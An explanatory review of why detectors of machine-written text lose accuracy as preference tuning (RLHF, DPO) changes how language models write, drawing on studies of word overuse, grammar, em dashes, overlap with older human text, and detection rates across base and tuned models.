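# Why detectors of machine-written text lose accuracy as preference tuning changes how models write

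## What a detector of machine-written text measures

A detector of machine-written text is a program that scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a passage. Most detectors can use only the wording, so they measure how closely the passage resembles the writing of certain models rather than the writing of people. Models change how they write from one release to the next, so a score that worked well for one model may be of little use for its successor.

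### How a language model is made

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words (100 tokens are roughly 70 English words). Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The meeting starts at", it might give "nine" a probability of 0.2, "noon" 0.1 and "purple" almost nothing. To write, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Many detectors instead run a model over an existing text, whoever wrote it, to get the probability of each token given the tokens before it.

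Training starts by teaching a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which the base model Llama 3.1 405B continues the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation begins with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar of 2009, as a scraped web page might.

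Instruction tuning continues the training on example requests paired with good answers. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but all the text now consists of requests and replies, so it learns to respond to a prompt instead of continuing it. Tülu 3 405B starts from the same Llama base model and has gone through this stage and later ones. It completes Lambert's prompt with two sentences about Bush's presidency and stops.

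Preference tuning trains a model on comparisons between whole answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that became standard, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The OpenAI team hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the instruction stage (about 13,000 prompts) and then ranked the model's own outputs. From rankings on 33,000 prompts, the team trained a reward model, a second network that predicts which output a rater would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards outputs with a high predicted preference. Raters preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, trains the language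 model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely about style, which is why it matters so much for detection. The style also reflects the tastes of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits the model to the preferences of their labelers and researchers, and they make no claim about human values in general.

Many recent models go through a further round of reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from a fixed rule, such as a check on the answer to a mathematics problem. Developers order the training stages differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes two open recipes. OLMo 2 went through instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers, while Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO and had one more alignment stage at the end. Two models called "preference-tuned"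 may therefore have been trained rather differently. The developers of both models released a copy after each stage, so anyone can compare the same model's writing before and after preference tuning.

### Three ways to identify machine text

A supervised detector is a classifier. Its developers collect texts by people and texts by language models, label them, and train a network to tell the two apart. The trained detector needs only the passage itself, which *MD-ProTector* (2026) gives as the reason such detectors suit large-scale deployment.

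A zero-shot detector uses no labelled examples. It runs a language model, called the scoring model, over the passage and computes a statistic from the token probabilities, on the assumption that machine text is more predictable to the scoring model than human text is. The scoring model is usually not the model that wrote the passage, because outsiders cannot access the token probabilities of the leading commercial models.

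A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's developer adds to text during generation. Anyone with the key can later test a passage for it. The method requires the developer's cooperation, and a test for one developer's watermark cannot show whether a passage came from a model that has no watermark.

### Thresholds and error rates

Suppose a detector gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and its operators flag every text that scores above a decision threshold of 0.9. They test it on 1,000 texts by people and 1,000 by an existing language model. They flag 10 of the human texts, so the false positive rate (FPR), the share of human texts flagged, is 1%. They flag 950 of the model's texts, so the true positive rate (TPR), the share of machine texts flagged, is 95%.

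Now a new model comes out, and all 1,000 of its texts score between 0.6 and 0.85. The TPR for the new model is zero. The FPR is still 1%, because with the detector and threshold fixed it depends only on the scores of the human texts, which have not changed. David (2026), in *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a thesis at the University of Waterloo, uses this fact to set his thresholds on human text alone, which is cheap and plentiful. It also means that operators who monitor only wrongful accusations would not notice that their detector was missing a new model's texts.

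The false positive rate (FPR) changes when human writing changes. For *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) trained a classifier on scientific abstracts from 2010 and ran it on later ones from before the spread of language models. It correctly classified 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 as human, but only 73.4% of those from 2020, so its FPR rose from about 14% to about 27% with no change in the language model. When they varied the language model instead, mainly the detection rate fell.

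The operators in the example could lower the threshold, but how many more human texts this would flag depends on how those texts score. Suppose 880 of the 1,000 human texts score below 0.6, 110 score between 0.85 and 0.9, and ten score above 0.9. A threshold of 0.6 then catches every text by the new model, but it also flags 120 human texts, an FPR of 12%.

Researchers often summarise this trade-off by plotting the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold and taking the area under the curve, known as AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. In the example, every text from the new model outscores 880 of the 1,000 human texts, which gives a fairly high AUROC of 0.88, but the detector catches none of the new model's texts at an FPR of 1%.

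Real detectors can also have a high AUROC but catch few machine texts at a low false positive rate (FPR). David tested Binoculars, a leading zero-shot detector, on academic text by GPT-4o and found an AUROC of 0.88 but a true positive rate (TPR) of 0% at 1% FPR. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 that caught fewer than 20% of machine texts at the same FPR. AUROC is an average over all thresholds, including many that no school or publisher could tolerate. The TPR at 1% FPR is the share of machine texts that score higher than 99% of human texts.

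Average accuracy can also hide whether a detector is useful at a low false positive rate (FPR). *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (2023) describes two hypothetical detectors with the same average accuracy. One identifies 1% of machine texts with certainty and guesses at random on the rest, and the other is right 50.5% of the time on all texts. The first has some use at a very low FPR, while the second has practically none.

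For these reasons, *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, treats TPR at 1% FPR as its main result and AUROC as secondary, citing the harm of false accusations. But measuring TPR at a low FPR requires many human texts. With 1,000 human texts, a 1% FPR means ten are wrongly flagged, and a 0.1% FPR means only one is. David considers many published figures at low FPR unreliable for this reason.

### Separability and transfer

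In the example, all of the new model's texts score between 0.6 and 0.85, and no human text does. A detector that flagged only scores in that range would separate the two perfectly. The existing detector misses all of the new model's texts because it has a single cut-off at 0.9.

Separability is how well the best possible detector trained for a given model could tell that model's text from human text, so it depends only on the two kinds of writing and not on which detectors exist. Transfer is how well a detector built on one model's text works on another model's text, so it depends on which detector someone has built and when.

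The accuracy of any detector is limited by how much machine and human writing differ. One measure of this difference is the total variation distance (TV), the largest amount, over all possible sets of texts, by which the probability that a machine text falls in the set exceeds the probability that a human text does. TV is 0 if the two kinds of writing are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. A detector with a fixed threshold flags some set of texts. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that a machine text falls in that set, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that a human text does, so the TPR can't exceed the FPR by more than TV. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the TPR and the share of human texts correctly passed, is therefore at most (1 + TV)/2, a bound that Ren and colleagues state for any classifier. If TV were 0.2, the best possible detector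 would reach a balanced accuracy of 60%, and a detector with an FPR of 1% would catch at most 21% of machine texts.

Nobody can compute the total variation distance (TV) between real human and machine prose, but researchers can estimate a lower bound by training a detector on the model's output and measuring how well it separates the two. According to the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), this distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows, so text that is hopeless to judge from one sentence may be easy to judge from fifty.

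By these measures, a model's text can be easy to separate from human text even when a detector trained on another model transfers poorly to it. David trained classifiers on the output of single OpenAI models, each starting from RoBERTa, a language model made for analysing text rather than writing it. At an FPR of 1%, the classifier trained on GPT-3.5 caught 22% of texts by the later o4-mini, while the one trained on o4-mini caught 98%. The 22% therefore reflects poor transfer from GPT-3.5 rather than a close resemblance between o4-mini's writing and a person's.

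Ren and colleagues found much the same on scientific abstracts. When training and test text came from the same model, their classifiers could nearly always tell it from human writing, with detection rates mostly above 89% even on single sentences. The commercial detector Pangram had near-perfect results on older models, but when GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, it flagged only 34% of the abstracts the new model wrote. It improved considerably with an update in May. Pangram's own test from the same period gave 99.5%. Ren and colleagues could not settle the discrepancy, though they suspect text length or their choice of prompt and data. Either way, the improvement suggests that the detector did not transfer well to the new model, because retraining would not have helped if the model's writing had become indistinguishable from human writing.

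### From GPT-2 to OpenAI's classifier of 2023

Detection was difficult even without preference tuning. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was a base model with no instruction or preference tuning. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) tested several detectors on its output in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. On the largest version, a simple classifier that weighed single words and word pairs reached 74% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and one built on RoBERTa reached about 95%. OpenAI had written in August 2019 that a deployed system would probably need 99.9% or more. When it released the RoBERTa detector that November, it said the detector was not accurate enough to use on its own.

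The 95% also held only under favourable conditions. A program can draw each token from the model's whole vocabulary or only from the most probable tokens, such as the top 40. When Solaiman and colleagues trained the RoBERTa detector on text made the restricted way, it was about 99% accurate on more such text and about 50% accurate on unrestricted text from the same models. Detectors trained on a suitable mixture did well on both, so here too machine text could be separated from human text, even though the detector trained only on restricted text did no better than chance on unrestricted text.

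After launching ChatGPT, OpenAI released another detector, described in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). It was a language model fine-tuned on pairs of human and machine texts about the same topic, with the machine texts coming from many models by several organisations. On a "challenge set" of English texts, it caught 26% of the machine texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones, even though OpenAI had set the public version's threshold to keep false positives low.

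The tool sorted texts into five bands by score, and The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models* lists the share of human and machine texts in each. Adding up the bands gives the error rates that other thresholds would have produced on the challenge set:

| Flag every text scoring above | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 (labelled "likely AI-generated") | 26% | 9% |
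| 0.9 | 54% | 30% |
| 0.45 | 88% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 95% |

A teacher could not use any of these settings. The tool would have had to wrongly flag nearly a third of the human writers to catch even half of the machine texts.

The classifier had an AUROC of 0.97 on its validation set and 0.66 on the challenge set. The Decoder reports corresponding figures of 0.95 and 0.43 for OpenAI's earlier classifier, evidently the GPT-2 detector. An AUROC of 0.43 means that the earlier classifier ranked human texts as more machine-like than machine texts more often than not. The drop between sets suggests poor transfer, but without a detector trained on the challenge texts, we can't tell how separable those texts were. OpenAI warned that classifiers of this kind can be extremely confident and wrong on text unlike their training data. It withdrew the newer classifier on 20 July 2023 because of its "low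 rate of accuracy", and said that it was researching better ways to establish the provenance of text.

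## How preference tuning changes a model's style

Preference tuning can make a rare phrase common even if raters only slightly prefer it. If two developers start from the same model but their raters disagree about the phrase, it can become common in one tuned model's text and rare in the other's. A detector that relies on the phrase to identify text from the first model will be of little use on text from the second.

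### The ideal result of preference tuning

A model trained only for high reward would drift towards odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore also penalise it for departing from the model they started with, usually the instruction-tuned one. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that DPO's training rule also limits changes from a fixed reference model while favouring preferred answers.

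If training struck the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the tuned model would follow this formula:

p(y|x) ∝ p_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here x is a prompt and y is a complete answer to it. The starting model gives that answer with probability p_ref(y|x), and the tuned model gives it with probability p(y|x). The reward for the answer is r(x,y). The positive number β (beta) sets how strongly tuning penalizes departures from the starting model, so the reward dominates when β is small, and the tuned model stays close to the starting model when β is large. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all possible answers, usually written Z, gives the actual probabilities.

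The formula follows from the training objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the tuned and starting models. This divergence is the average of log(p/p_ref) over the tuned model's answers. If p* is the distribution in the formula, the objective can be rewritten as β log Z − β KL(p‖p*). The first term does not depend on the tuned model. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* maximises the objective.

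Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of the starting model's answers, and including it adds 0.2 to the reward of an otherwise equal answer. With β at 0.05, the odds of the phrase rise by a factor of exp(0.2/0.05) = exp(4) ≈ 55, from 1:99 to about 55:99, so it now appears in about 36% of answers. If the phrase instead lowers the reward by 0.2, its odds fall by the same factor, and it appears in about one answer in 5,400. Two releases tuned from the same model could therefore differ almost 2,000-fold in how often they use the phrase.

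A reward of 0.2 reflects only a mild preference. Developers usually train a reward model so that the difference in reward between two answers equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. A difference of 0.2 therefore means raters choose the answer with the phrase 55% of the time.

Training only approximates the formula. It stops after a limited number of steps. It also adjusts one network's weights, which all prompts share, rather than the probability of each answer separately, so a habit that earns reward on one kind of prompt can spread to others. The reward model is an estimate from a limited number of comparisons. The formula explains why small preferences can have large effects, but it can't predict how common a given phrase will become.

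### Word overuse and the preferences of raters

The best-known stylistic trait of tuned models is their overuse of certain words. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious reason. ChatGPT-3.5 also overused 21 of these words when it wrote abstracts, including "delve" and "intricate". The words were far more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in other scientific abstracts, news text and Wikipedia, so the model was probably not just copying the word frequencies of its training data. Juzek and Ward also tested whether people prefer abstracts with these words, but the result was inconclusive. Participants seemed to have become wary of "delve" in an opening sentence.

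*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for words that tuning might have promoted. It gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, and compared the continuations. One version was the base model and the other, Llama Instruct, had gone through instruction tuning and DPO. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model to 51.4 in the tuned one, and the verb "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of them more often than the human authors had in the real second halves. A few words made the list by accident, such as "radar", which is there because several of the abstracts were about radar and the tuned model stayed on topic better.

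For the rater test, Juzek and Ward had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They discarded versions with notorious words such as "delve" and scored the rest by how heavily they used the words that tuning had made more common. They chose 30 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of the same abstract, matched for approximate length. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and asked which version they preferred. After exclusions, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% favoured the version with more of the tuned model's words.

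If this preference is real, 52.4% corresponds to a reward of about 0.1. With β at 0.05, that reward would raise the odds of a feature appearing almost sevenfold, taking it from 1% of answers to about 6%. The two versions differed in several words, so the reward for any single word would be smaller.

The statistical evidence is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs. They also ran a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 2.4-point lead over an even split is about 1.5 standard errors and could easily be chance. The regression result looks highly significant in the paper because the test compares the average preference with zero instead of 50%.

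The results for "nuanced", the word that increased most, also fit the theory poorly. When the high-scoring version contained it, only 46.6% of ratings favoured that version, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to participants, as "delve" had before, though they had not planned this comparison and say it needs more data. If they are right, people came to dislike the word after models started using it more, and training the next model on new ratings would make it use the word less.

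Reward models offer a more direct test, because they supply the reward in RLHF. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin construction "not X, but Y", whose English equivalent many readers take as a sign of chatbot writing. It was 2.5 to 9.2 times as frequent in text from five commercial models as in a human reference corpus. The team reordered the construction to "Y, not X" in answers that contained it, then scored both versions with five publicly available reward models.

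They looked in particular at sentences where the contrast was correct but unnecessary. Excluding ties, three of the reward models preferred "not X, but Y" in 68% to 77% of comparisons. A fourth had a weaker preference for it, and the fifth preferred the reordered version. The three clear preferences remained when they included only pairs with equal general-quality scores. So a developer's choice of reward model can decide whether a construction gains or loses reward, as in the worked example. The experiment can't show which reward models, if any, shaped the five commercial systems.

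### Grammar and rhetoric in base and tuned models

Habits of grammar are harder to notice than individual words, which a developer or a user can easily remove. *Do LLMs write like humans?*, by Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), is the most detailed comparison. They gave six models roughly the first 500 words of English texts from six genres, from academic articles to television scripts, with instructions to continue in the same style. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes. They compared the results with the human authors' next 500 words, using 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber developed to describe how kinds of writing differ.

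The Llama base models used most features at close to human rates, while the tuned models' rates were much further from human ones. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", at 5.3 times the human rate. It used nominalizations, nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", at 2.1 times the human rate. The tuned Llama models also tended towards dense prose with many nouns. The tuned models' vocabulary differed from that of human writing too. For example, "tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's continuations, regardless of genre.

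Model size affected style much less than tuning did. When Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier to identify whether a person or one of the six models had written a text, most of its errors came from confusing the two sizes of the same model. It also distinguished human text from tuned models' text more easily than from base models' text.

Reinhart and colleagues attribute the change to "instruction tuning", but they use the term for everything that happens between the base model and the released one, including training on human ratings. Their comparison shows that this whole process changed Llama's style, but not how much each stage contributed. They had no base model to compare with GPT-4o.

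Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used a similar design with 16 models in English and Czech. They combined Biber's features into broader dimensions, such as how narrative or conversational a text is. They measured how much each model's continuation differed from the human one, relative to the variation between two halves of the same human text. In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human text, with a shift about as large as the one between the two halves. Davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, also did well, especially on a dimension where nearly every other model failed. Most models shifted towards more informational and explicit prose.

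The same comparison was not possible in Czech because neither base model could produce usable text. The best model in Czech, Claude 3 Opus, was about as far from human style as the worst models were in English. The finding that base models write more like people is therefore based on English, where models have the most training data.

In the English experiment, base models continued the text, but tuned models tended to answer or summarise it, so Milička and colleagues had to add an instruction to continue in the same style. That instruction may account for some of the measured difference.

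Tuned models show some of the same habits when they have no human text to imitate. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) had seven tuned open models write text for a described situation, such as a forum for short stories or a conversation between particular speakers. The study covered five kinds of English, and no model matched the human distribution of features in any of them. Nearly every model again overused present participial clauses and nominalizations; the exception was the Qwen models' fiction.

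Nieth and colleagues found that models from the same family clustered together in style even when their sizes differed greatly, but Milička and colleagues found that models from the same company usually did not cluster. The two results may be compatible because the families that Nieth and colleagues tested consist mostly of different sizes from one generation, while Milička and colleagues compared successive releases such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Style may change more from one release to the next than from one size to another. If so, a new release would be a bigger problem for a detector than a larger version of a familiar model.

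In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) compared two generations of language models. They had the models write opening paragraphs for *New York Times* articles from the headline and the first three words, then analysed the results with a formal grammar of English. The older models were base models from 2023 (LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral), and the newer ones were tuned models (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3, a later Mistral and GPT-4o). Human paragraphs from both periods served as a control.

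| | Average sentence length (tokens) | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 2023 | 22 | 33% |
| *New York Times*, 2025 | 22 | 32% |
| Older base models | 18–19 | 35–39% |
| Newer tuned models | 26–30 | 1–4% |

Human news writing barely changed, but the models went from writing slightly shorter sentences than journalists to writing clearly longer ones, and they almost stopped writing short sentences. The newer models also used a narrower range of grammatical constructions and word types. They wrote more participial phrases, such as "killing all on board", and fewer names, dates and measurements. GPT-4o hardly ever quoted anyone. If a detector had learned to associate short sentences with machines, that association would have been backwards two years later, when short sentences were more typical of journalists.

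The comparison does not show that tuning caused the change, because the older models are all base models and the newer ones are all tuned. The newer models also had more training data, and most were larger. The two Mistral models are the closest match, since both have 7 billion parameters. The share of short sentences fell from 38% in the base model to 4% in the tuned one, so size can't explain the whole effect. But the prompts also differed. The older models continued the text, while the newer ones were told to act as a professional journalist and write a paragraph of two or three sentences, which could easily discourage short sentences.

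### Em dashes and markdown

The em dash shows that tuning does not always exaggerate the same habits, so a detector cannot learn them just once. Many readers treat frequent em dashes as a sign of machine writing. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted them in essays by 12 tuned models from five companies. Most models wrote ten essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics, then ten more under an instruction to use flowing prose and avoid markdown, the plain-text notation for headings, bullet points and bold type.

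| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words | With the instruction to avoid markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, with a range of 0.33 to 17.12. A rule that flagged frequent em dashes would flag text from GPT-4.1 and some human essays, but miss text from GPT-5.4 and Llama.

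Freeburg also ran the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on essay topics. It produced 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words, while the tuned version produced none. Headings, bullet points and similar markdown features fell from 28 to 5. So in this model tuning suppressed em dashes, which readers commonly attribute to tuning. The true base rate is uncertain because the base model produced only four em dashes in 8,186 words, and all four could come from one essay. The tuned rate is more certain because the two tuned Llama models produced no em dashes in about 40,000 words.

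Freeburg argues that models pick up a tendency to mark structure with dashes from the large amount of markdown in their pretraining data, and that RLHF (Freeburg's shorthand for all training after the base model) then amplifies or suppresses it. The differences between companies and the fall in em dash use from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 are consistent with this effect of RLHF. Freeburg also cites a public statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had adjusted the frequency of em dashes in response to user preference. But Llama 3.1 8B is the only model that Freeburg compared with its own base version, so the data can't show that RLHF increased em dash use in GPT-4.1, Claude or DeepSeek V3.

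The markdown explanation is even harder to test, because frequent dashes can be attributed to markdown and amplification, and an absence of dashes to suppression. Freeburg concedes this and proposes a better test, using a model whose pretraining data contains little markdown.

Instructions also affect how often models use em dashes. In a further test, Freeburg told four models not to use them. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped completely, but GPT-4.1 still produced 3.86 per 1,000 words. Genre may matter too, since Gude and colleagues found very few em dashes in GPT-4o's news paragraphs, while in Freeburg's essays the same model used them more often than the average human writer.

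### Other sources of a model's style

Most of these studies compare a base model with a finished one, so they can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of instruction tuning. Juzek and Ward attribute word overuse mainly to preference tuning, partly because they know of no evidence that instruction tuning contributes to it. Later work casts doubt on instruction tuning having no effect on style. Peng and colleagues traced "not X, but Y" through several open models whose developers released a copy after each training stage, and found that both instruction tuning and preference tuning tended to make it more common.

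*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked a range of habits that Tülu 3 had learned from its instruction data. DPO and the later reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. The researchers found no simple way to predict which habits would grow, though they think the answers that DPO's comparison data favours and disfavours would probably explain part of it. This fits the formula, in which the reward multiplies the starting model's probabilities, p_ref. Those probabilities already reflect habits from the instruction data, so a habit survives unless the reward works strongly against it.

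Which tuning stage narrows a model's output more can differ even within one model family. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how widely OLMo 2 spreads its probability over possible continuations. Instruction tuning narrowed this range by 42% and DPO by 21% in the 7-billion-parameter version, compared with 15% and 26% in the 13-billion-parameter version. A narrower range generally means less varied text, and it leaves less room for a watermark. The measurement does not show which words or constructions the model comes to favour.

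Some habits of tuned models come from pretraining data rather than tuning. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o joined clauses with words such as "and" less often than people do, while Llama 3 did so more often. The Llama base models had the same habit, so tuning did not introduce it. Pretraining data also changes between model generations. Milička and colleagues value the base model davinci-002 because it predates the practice of training on text by other language models, and they could not rule out such text in the data for newer base models like Llama 3.1. A recent base model may therefore already have some habits of earlier tuned models, in which case comparing it with its own tuned version would understate the effect of tuning.

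Nieth and colleagues suggest that the amount of instruction data matters too. In four of the five kinds of text, Apertus 70B, trained on about 4 million instruction examples, wrote more like people than Llama 3.3 70B, trained on over 10 million. But the two models also differ in their pretraining data and preference tuning, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A company can change a model's style without any training by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo with a one-paragraph instruction to continue the text, and again with a long system prompt leaked from ChatGPT. With the long prompt, the style of the model's English output was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to that of its own output with the short prompt. Detector developers who collect training text through an API, where they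 choose the system prompt, may therefore get a different style from the one that users of the chat product see.

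## Whether tuned text is easier or harder to detect than base-model text

Preference tuning favors answers that read well to raters, and it removes some signs of machine writing, which could make the text harder to detect. Base models repeat themselves and wander off the subject, as Llama did when it moved from George W. Bush to a gambling law. Tuned models do this much less. But tuning also adds patterns that a detector can use instead.

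Suppose ten phrases each appear in 1% of human texts and 1% of a base model's texts, and preference tuning raises each to 36%, as in the worked example on rewards. If the phrases occur independently, a detector that flags every text with at least three of them catches about 76% of the tuned model's texts. It flags only about one in 9,000 human texts and the same share of the base model's texts, because it doesn't check for other signs of machine writing, such as rambling.

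### Three continuations of the same opening

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on base and tuned versions of the same models. They took the openings of 500 human texts, 100 each from college essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, short fiction and opinion pieces. Nearly all the texts predate ChatGPT. For each opening, they compared the human author's continuation with one by a base model and one by its tuned version. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo and Tülu families.

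Longer texts are easier to classify, so they kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human continuation. They also filtered out base-model outputs that had broken down, for example into repetition, because those would have been too easy to detect.

Pangram flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts and 9.2% of the base models' texts as machine-written. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. GPTZero was 90.9% accurate at telling tuned text from human text. If the two classes were about equal in size, that accuracy means it wrongly flagged roughly 3% of the human texts, about the same rate as for base-model text. This estimate is rough because the accuracy figure averages over uneven groups of texts.

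The base models' continuations passed as human even though they were rated worse than the tuned models'. In a smaller comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged pairs of base and tuned continuations, and preferred the tuned one about 94% of the time for fluency and 97% for relevance. One of the researchers rated 20 such pairs without knowing which model wrote which, and also favoured the tuned versions.

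The size of the tuned model made little difference. Across 11 tuned models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, Pangram's detection rate was never below 95.6%. Pangram has released a larger version, Pangram 4. The Decoder reports that it misses far fewer machine texts in the company's own tests, so the 9.2% may not hold for the current product.

Nearly all the other detectors also flagged tuned text more often than base-model text. The exception was Fast-DetectGPT, a zero-shot detector that Anand and colleagues consider unreliable because it wrongly flagged more human texts. They point out that the gap between tuned and base-model text was largest for the most accurate detectors. But they measured accuracy only on tuned and human text, so catching more tuned text raises a detector's accuracy and usually widens its gap, while catching more base-model text doesn't affect its accuracy.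 The pattern is therefore partly a result of how they ranked the detectors.

A bigger problem is that the two versions of each model received different prompts. The base model continued the human opening, which usually followed a short label such as "The following is a short story". The tuned model was asked to write, for example, a news article about a given subject, beginning with part of the same opening. That request alone could bring out a chatbot's style.

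To check this, Anand and colleagues gave the base and tuned versions of three models the same plain-text prompt. Detectors still flagged the tuned version more often, by 50.7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 30.8 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 89.9 for Gemma 2 9B. So the gap is real, but the form of the prompt probably explains much of it for Qwen. The tuned models also wrote noticeably worse with the plain prompt, which makes the check hard to interpret precisely.

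Like most comparisons of base and finished models, this one can't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of instruction tuning.

### Overlap with older human text

Anand and colleagues also compared the texts without using a detector. They built a searchable index of about 3.5 terabytes of text, nearly all from before 2023, and measured how much of each continuation already appeared there word for word. Their main measure is overlap density:

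ρ(t) = (1/N) × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N)

Here t is a text of N words, and ℓᵢ is the length of the longest run of words that starts at word i and appears somewhere in the index. The density is the average of these lengths. For example, if the index contains the whole phrase "turnips need cool weather", the lengths are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the density is 2.5. If it contains only "turnips need" and "cool weather", the lengths are 2, 1, 2 and 1, and the density is 1.5. A high density means the text consists largely of word sequences that someone has already written.

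| Average overlap density | Human | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 |
| News articles | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 |
| Short fiction | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 |

Human text was highest and tuned text lowest in all five genres. Counting only runs of at least ten words gave the same order. In news articles, such runs covered 55% of the words in human continuations, 25% in base-model ones and 12% in tuned ones.

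Tuned text is further from human text than base-model text is, both in the table and in the results from Pangram and GPTZero. The two detectors rarely flagged base-model text, much as if people had written it, but by overlap density it is closer to tuned text than to human text in every genre.

The human scores are probably too high, however. The index includes some of the collections that the human texts came from, such as a website of student essays, so some human continuations may match their own copies in it. The base models' scores may be inflated as well. A base model given the opening of a published article may reproduce part of the article if it was in its training data, while a tuned model asked to write about the subject is less likely to do so. Overlap also measures only shared wording, which is one part of style.

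In a further experiment, Anand and colleagues intervened on the internal activations of tuned models. They found that in many of these models, much of the style that detectors respond to is concentrated in one component.

### One model after each stage of training

Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability of LLM-Generated Texts*, separated the training stages by comparing Llama-7B, a base model from 2023, with versions of it after instruction tuning and after RLHF. The two tasks were following general instructions and answering questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where many of the questions are about programming. For each version, they ran Fast-DetectGPT and GPTZero on 100 machine texts and 100 human texts.

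| AUROC | Base model | After instruction tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Instruction following, GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Question answering, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Question answering, GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

On instruction following, both detectors improved at each stage. On question answering, Fast-DetectGPT got worse at each stage, while GPTZero improved and then declined. With 100 texts per class, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03. The rises from base model to RLHF on instruction following are much too large to be due to chance. The changes on question answering are only about twice their standard errors, so it is safest to conclude that tuning had no clear effect there.

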